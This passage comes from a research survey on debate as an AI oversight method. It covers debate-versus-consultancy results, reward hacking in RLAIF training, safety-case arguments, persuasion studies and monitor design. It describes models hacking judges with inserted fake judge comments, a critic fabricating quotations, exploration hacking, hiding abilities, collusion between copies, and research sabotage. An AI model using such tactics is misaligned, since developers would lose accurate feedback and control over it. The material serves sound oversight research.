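| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
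| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. In maths, every judge did worse with consultancy than when shown only the answer, so answer-only judging is the harder baseline to beat. With gpt-oss, for example, debate beat consultancy by six points but did no better than answer-only judging. Debate's large gains over answer-only judging, of 15 to 19 points, came from both pairs on the puzzles and the larger Qwen pair on code. In those three cases, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was also 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy. Accepting wrong answers during training would teach a model to repeat its mistakes.

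Even when the critic outperforms the judge, the judge still has to check the critic's points. In a review of transcripts where the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict on code, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that even where debate helped, judges were often just adopting the view of a more capable critic.

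The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions and ability. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the gap between debate and consultancy fell from 14 points to 7 with simpler instructions. With a stronger judge as well, it fell to 2 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Debate scores hardly changed, but the judges did much better without debate.

One reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges accept more answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that this explains only about one of the 14 points, and that debate also raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points in that case. The reader also argued that a critic who is free to agree resembles part of a grading system more than a debate opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their set-up was not adversarial. This matters for training because a critic with nothing to gain from objecting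 is more credible than one who is rewarded for every solution the judge rejects.

### Reward hacking with and without an opponent

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob was a critic of the second kind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared training Alice with Bob to training her alone on the judge's verdicts, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Alice was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A third version of Alice was trained on the answer key to give an approximate upper limit.

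To measure hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{R_{+}W_{-}-W_{+}R_{-}}{\sqrt{(R_{+}+R_{-})(W_{+}+W_{-})(R_{+}+W_{+})(R_{-}+W_{-})}}$$

Here *R* is the number of Alice's right answers and *W* is the number of her wrong ones. A plus sign marks the answers the judge accepts, and a minus sign marks those it rejects. A judge scores 1 if its verdicts are always correct and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth.

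Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If Alice becomes more persuasive but no better at maths, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.96, while the coefficient would fall to 0.20.

Something like this happened when Alice trained alone. Her reward kept rising, the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob as her opponent, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on the answer key.

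The gain in peak accuracy was therefore only about two points. The stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The evidence comes from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer key. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

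When Alice trained alone, her main trick was to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not learn these tricks, but she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

A trick of this kind can work on any question, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few. When the researchers trained models on a fifth of the problems, the models' ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than their ability to solve them did. Training on a few badly judged tasks could therefore teach a model tricks that it uses on many others.

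Other ways of helping the judge did worse than training Alice alone. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, hacking set in faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster.

Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when Alice could reply to Bob, and Alice nearly matched the accuracy she had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. In the May study, by contrast, rebuttals had made almost no difference. That study measured verdicts before any training, so it could not show whether a reply makes a judge harder to exploit during training.

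### The critic can hack the judge too

In most runs, Bob was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way in a run where he was simply told to argue against her. Once Bob objects to almost everything, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that he objects. It can learn only from the flaws he points to, and only if it can check them.

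Some of Bob's objections were useful, such as those that identified steps Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, or demands in bold and capitals that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error. Against the weakened judge, Bob regularly made up quotations from Alice's solution.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Bob, the critic, won almost every debate in early trials without a word limit. The researchers restored the balance by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think training on debates will usually lead the critic to hack the judge unless there is a restriction like this. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake.

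A separate experiment used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to classify the solutions well himself. This suggests that a critic who knows the truth may still struggle to convince a weak judge.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In early experiments, the DeepMind team found untrained critics no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little benefit from optimizing the critic. It imitated training by generating many solutions and choosing the one the judge rated highest. On coding tasks and formal proofs, choosing from more solutions made the chosen one less accurate when the judge saw no critique. Adding critiques counteracted this drop in accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference.

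These results may not conflict. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and choosing among existing solutions can't produce a trick the model would never have tried. A fixed critic might be adequate until Alice learns to get past it.

### Tasks without an answer key

A judge can check claims about maths, code and grid puzzles. For example, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through it. With a research plan or an essay, the judge may have to choose between two plausible opinions, which is closer to cheap talk. The May and August studies both leave open whether their results extend to such tasks. Developers most need a judge for these tasks, because they can reward maths answers by comparing them with an answer key.

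Even an answer key can be a poor guide to quality. The August experiment rewarded only a correct final answer, so a judge who found a bad step in Alice's reasoning might still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer was right. This differs from the ledger dispute described earlier, where finding one bad entry was enough to decide who was right.

Programming tests can be wrong too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier trials on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues blamed the tests and instructions more than the debates, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required three files in the same folder to have the same name. Elasky and colleagues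 could repair mistakes like that, but there may be no agreed way to correct a disputed verdict on a research plan.

The DeepMind team could also tell from the answer key that their restrictions on Bob were working. Alice's accuracy collapsed without them, according to a companion post to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A developer training a model to write research plans would see only the judge's verdicts, and would find it much harder to tell whether Bob was winning because the plans were bad or because he was fooling the judge. The post suggests using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. That could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss any that fool both.

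## What must hold for a debate's verdict to be trusted when the debaters have other aims?

In the training experiments, both players tried to win, and the danger was that they would do so by fooling the judge. A more capable system might also have aims that winning doesn't serve, such as getting a false result past its developers, and so might sometimes prefer to lose.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate anyway. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that an AI company uses for its own research. The agent does one to two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre, then sends back a paper, and the developers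 reset the centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training on debates keeps that share below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

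If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts were independent, they would be only 66% sure that all four are true. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

### Debaters who want to win

Training rewards a debater only for winning, so strategies that win more should replace those that win less, whatever the model wanted at the start. But training can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose Bob knows a good objection to some kind of false claim but never raises it, so that the developers won't learn of it. He is never rewarded for raising it, so training can't teach him to do so. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

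Buhl and colleagues reply that a developer can show that the model isn't giving up much reward without having to identify the model's aims, and that this is enough. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing near her best. This test could fail because Bob may be a copy of the same model and may hold back too. They list several other ideas but admit that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

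Today's models at least hold fairly stable opinions, which allows a mild test of how a debater's own views affect how it debates. In October 2025, before their experiment with human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues put 300 moral and other contentious questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*). They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording.

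Before a debate or a consultancy, the researchers told a model that the judge leaned against its opinion, and let it choose which side to argue. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such persona and was instructed to be objective.

The models often dropped their own opinion and took the side they expected the judge to favor, but they rarely did so when they had no information about the judge. A debater who wants to win would behave the same way, so the result is mildly reassuring about this condition, though less so about the models' honesty.

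All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge model shared the debaters' opinions, which would usually have given a debater arguing for its own opinion the easier side. When both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever argued it. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, rated the models' arguments against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant than their arguments for those opinions. The questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the debaters' opinions made verdicts more or less accurate.

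### Collusion

Within a single debate, Alice and Bob have nothing to bargain over, because whatever one gains the other loses. This protects the judge only if rewards are all the debaters care about. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes as a limitation that simple debate assumes both debaters will faithfully act as opponents. Two copies of one model could share an aim outside the game, in which case Bob could deliberately accept Alice's false midpoint in the ledger dispute.

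The copies might coordinate without communicating, since each could predict the other by asking what it would do itself. Buhl and colleagues raise this possibility for agents in separate runs of the data centre, where resetting the machines would not prevent it. People can't judge every training debate, so a model would simulate their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues also worry that this model might misrepresent human judgement to help the system in training.

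The best defence against collusion is that Bob loses reward by colluding. If he exposes even one false claim in a hundred, he earns more in that debate than in the others, and training makes him more likely to do it again. Collusion can therefore last only if he almost never tries exposing a false claim. That would be exploration hacking, so a guarantee against exploration hacking would also deal with much of the collusion problem. Developers could test whether the simulated judge is capable of the planning and deception that collusion requires, but it is unclear whether a judge capable enough for its role would lack those abilities.

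### Errors that favour one side

A judge can make many random mistakes without ruining the training signal. If the judge picks the wrong side in one debate in five, at random, an honest debater still wins 80% of the time. Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn to look for them.

Buhl and colleagues divide this condition into two parts. Human verdicts must be close enough to the truth, and the simulated judge's verdicts must be close enough to the human ones. Developers can check human verdicts on maths problems with known answers, but people may have different weaknesses on questions nobody can check. The format of the debate can also add errors. A debater might use "safe" in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim at a time would accept both. Cross-examination can expose the shift in meaning, but prover-estimator debate carries no penalty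 for it.

There is now good evidence that AI systems can easily persuade people and that people are bad at noticing when a persuader is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

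The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the human debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

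The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agree have less room to move. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would not help a debate judge, who has to give a verdict straight away.

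Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they are evidence about consultancy more than about debate. They imply that an overseer can't rely on a sense of being lied to, but not that two AI debaters would mislead a judge, because an opponent who writes just as fast can point out which of the 37 claims is false. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) found that more persuasive debaters had a stronger incentive to answer truthfully, while consultancy created less of an incentive than leaving the judge without help. A dishonest debater could still gain by making many claims if a false claim takes one sentence to make and five to refute. Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim removes most of that advantage, but setting equal word limits in an open exchange does not.

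Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not determine which true arguments the debaters select or what else the judge comes to believe.

### Finding the honest strategy

The proofs about debate show that a good honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that it will, which is that computers can quickly find the equilibria of related games small enough to list every position in a table. But nobody could list every possible debate, and training by small adjustments might settle on a strategy that is only better than similar ones. In the Google DeepMind experiment, training produced a critic that objected to almost everything.

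Honest debaters may also know things they can't argue for. An experienced researcher can often tell that a project won't work but can't lay out the reasons step by step, and a model may learn the same kind of judgement from millions of examples. An argument that broke this judgement into steps a judge could check might be enormous. If so, training would favour answers that are easy to defend over answers that are right.

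Obfuscated arguments are a further obstacle, because prover-estimator debate handles them only when the honest argument is stable. The later protocol from Li and colleagues has the same limit. But under that protocol honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't depend on two models reaching an equilibrium together. The developer would still have to show that training finds the honest strategy.

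### Affordable mistakes

An error rate of 1% may be fine for an agent that suggests experiments but disastrous for one that controls a power grid. The safety case is therefore limited to low-stakes uses, where it takes many bad decisions to do serious harm. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between training updates, *T* the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. The total harm is then at most proportional to

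$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

The first term is the loss from adapting to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, and more frequent updates reduce it. The second term is the loss from mistakes that the debates don't catch, and it grows in proportion to how much work the agent does.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions. If errors happened independently, the chance of 30 in one run would be less than one in a million. But a scheming agent's errors would not be independent. Over 100 runs, a 1% average allows 1,000 bad actions, and all of them could fall in a single run. This is why Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre between runs, and why coordination between copies would break the argument.

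As a further check, the developers would use a paper only if it passed several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, all ten of ten debates would miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if the paper exploited a mistake that the judge always makes, every debate would miss it. Whether mistakes are tolerable therefore depends on whether the judge repeats the same errors across debates, as well as on the setting.

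In high-stakes uses, developers couldn't wait for the agent to make a mistake and then retrain it. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on proposed actions before the agent takes them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that safety cases for alignment instead tend to justify a system that developers have already built. This seems less true of the debate-based safety case, which specifies an agent's training and working conditions before the agent exists. But its details are hypothetical, and it works through only one of the three ways it identifies that the agent could do harm.

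### What economic theory adds

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender can't misreport, so it leaves out the harder problem with an AI adviser, which is knowing whether its answers are true. It does address the easier problem of getting the adviser to share what it knows. A sender whose payoff graph bends upwards reveals everything, so a developer might try to give an AI system a reward of that shape. But a developer who sets the reward can already penalize the system for refusing to answer. Bayesian persuasion also assumes that someone can list the possible states of the world in advance, and that the receiver changes her mind only by Bayes' rule. The people in the persuasion experiments don't fit that last assumption, since false claims seemed to work on them about as well as true ones.

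*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a developer who doesn't know an agent's preferences, information or abilities. The agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake one it lacks. The developer commits to rewards or permissions that depend on what the agent reports and does. These must make the agent at least as well off reporting honestly and following instructions as it would be if it lied, disobeyed or did both.

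In one application, a developer tests a model and then decides how much freedom to give it. If more capable models are less biased, the developer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities. The developer then does as well as if it had known each model's abilities and bias. If more capable models are more biased, they hide their abilities because the developer would give them less freedom if it knew. Testing is then useless, and the developer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

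Another application puts a weak monitor in charge of a strong actor, with the same squared losses as in the savings example. The actor knows the right figure, θ, but wants θ + *b*. The monitor doesn't know θ but can see the actor's bias, *b*, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, here ten points. The human can let the monitor approve or block the actor, limit the actions it may choose, or set its rewards. The formulas in the paper give these expected losses for the human:

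| What the monitor may do | Actor has no bias | Actor has a bias of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Limit the actor's choices | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Set the actor's rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A monitor with full control over rewards makes the actor do what the monitor wants, so the human loses the same amount whether or not the actor is biased. Giving the monitor this control is best for the human if the chance of a biased actor is above about 12%. Between about 9% and 12%, limiting the actor's choices is best, and below about 9%, it is best to let the monitor only approve or block. Giving the monitor more power helps only if the actor is likely enough to be worse than the monitor.

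The human can do better by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. Bergemann and colleagues design a menu under which the monitor always reports the actor's bias truthfully and the actor always chooses θ. The human only needs to know a limit on the monitor's bias. Each reward schedule on the menu also includes rewards for two absurd actions, such as holding 160% or −60% in stocks. After a true report, the actor has no reason to take either action. After a false report, the actor sometimes takes one, and the monitor loses more than it could gain by lying. But an honest mistake has the same effect. If the monitor underestimated the bias by two points, the actor would take an absurd action 2% of the time. Full honesty from two human advisers was fragile for a similar reason.

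Competition between biased agents can also work in theory. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that bring two agents as close as the designer likes to the right action, even though the designer doesn't know either agent's bias. But the biases must point in opposite directions and be related in a way the designer knows. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies several AI advisers who commit to reporting rules, as in Bayesian persuasion. None of them has to share the user's aims, as long as some weighted average of their aims comes close to the user's. So a client who cares about both risk and return could use one adviser who cares only about risk and another who cares only about return. But two copies of the same model may share a bias, which averaging would not remove.

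The framework of Bergemann and colleagues is also static, as they acknowledge. Its agents weigh a reward against their own preferences once. An exploration-hacking model gives up reward now so that training won't change what it does later. A theory of exploration hacking would have to include how rewards affect the agent's future preferences.
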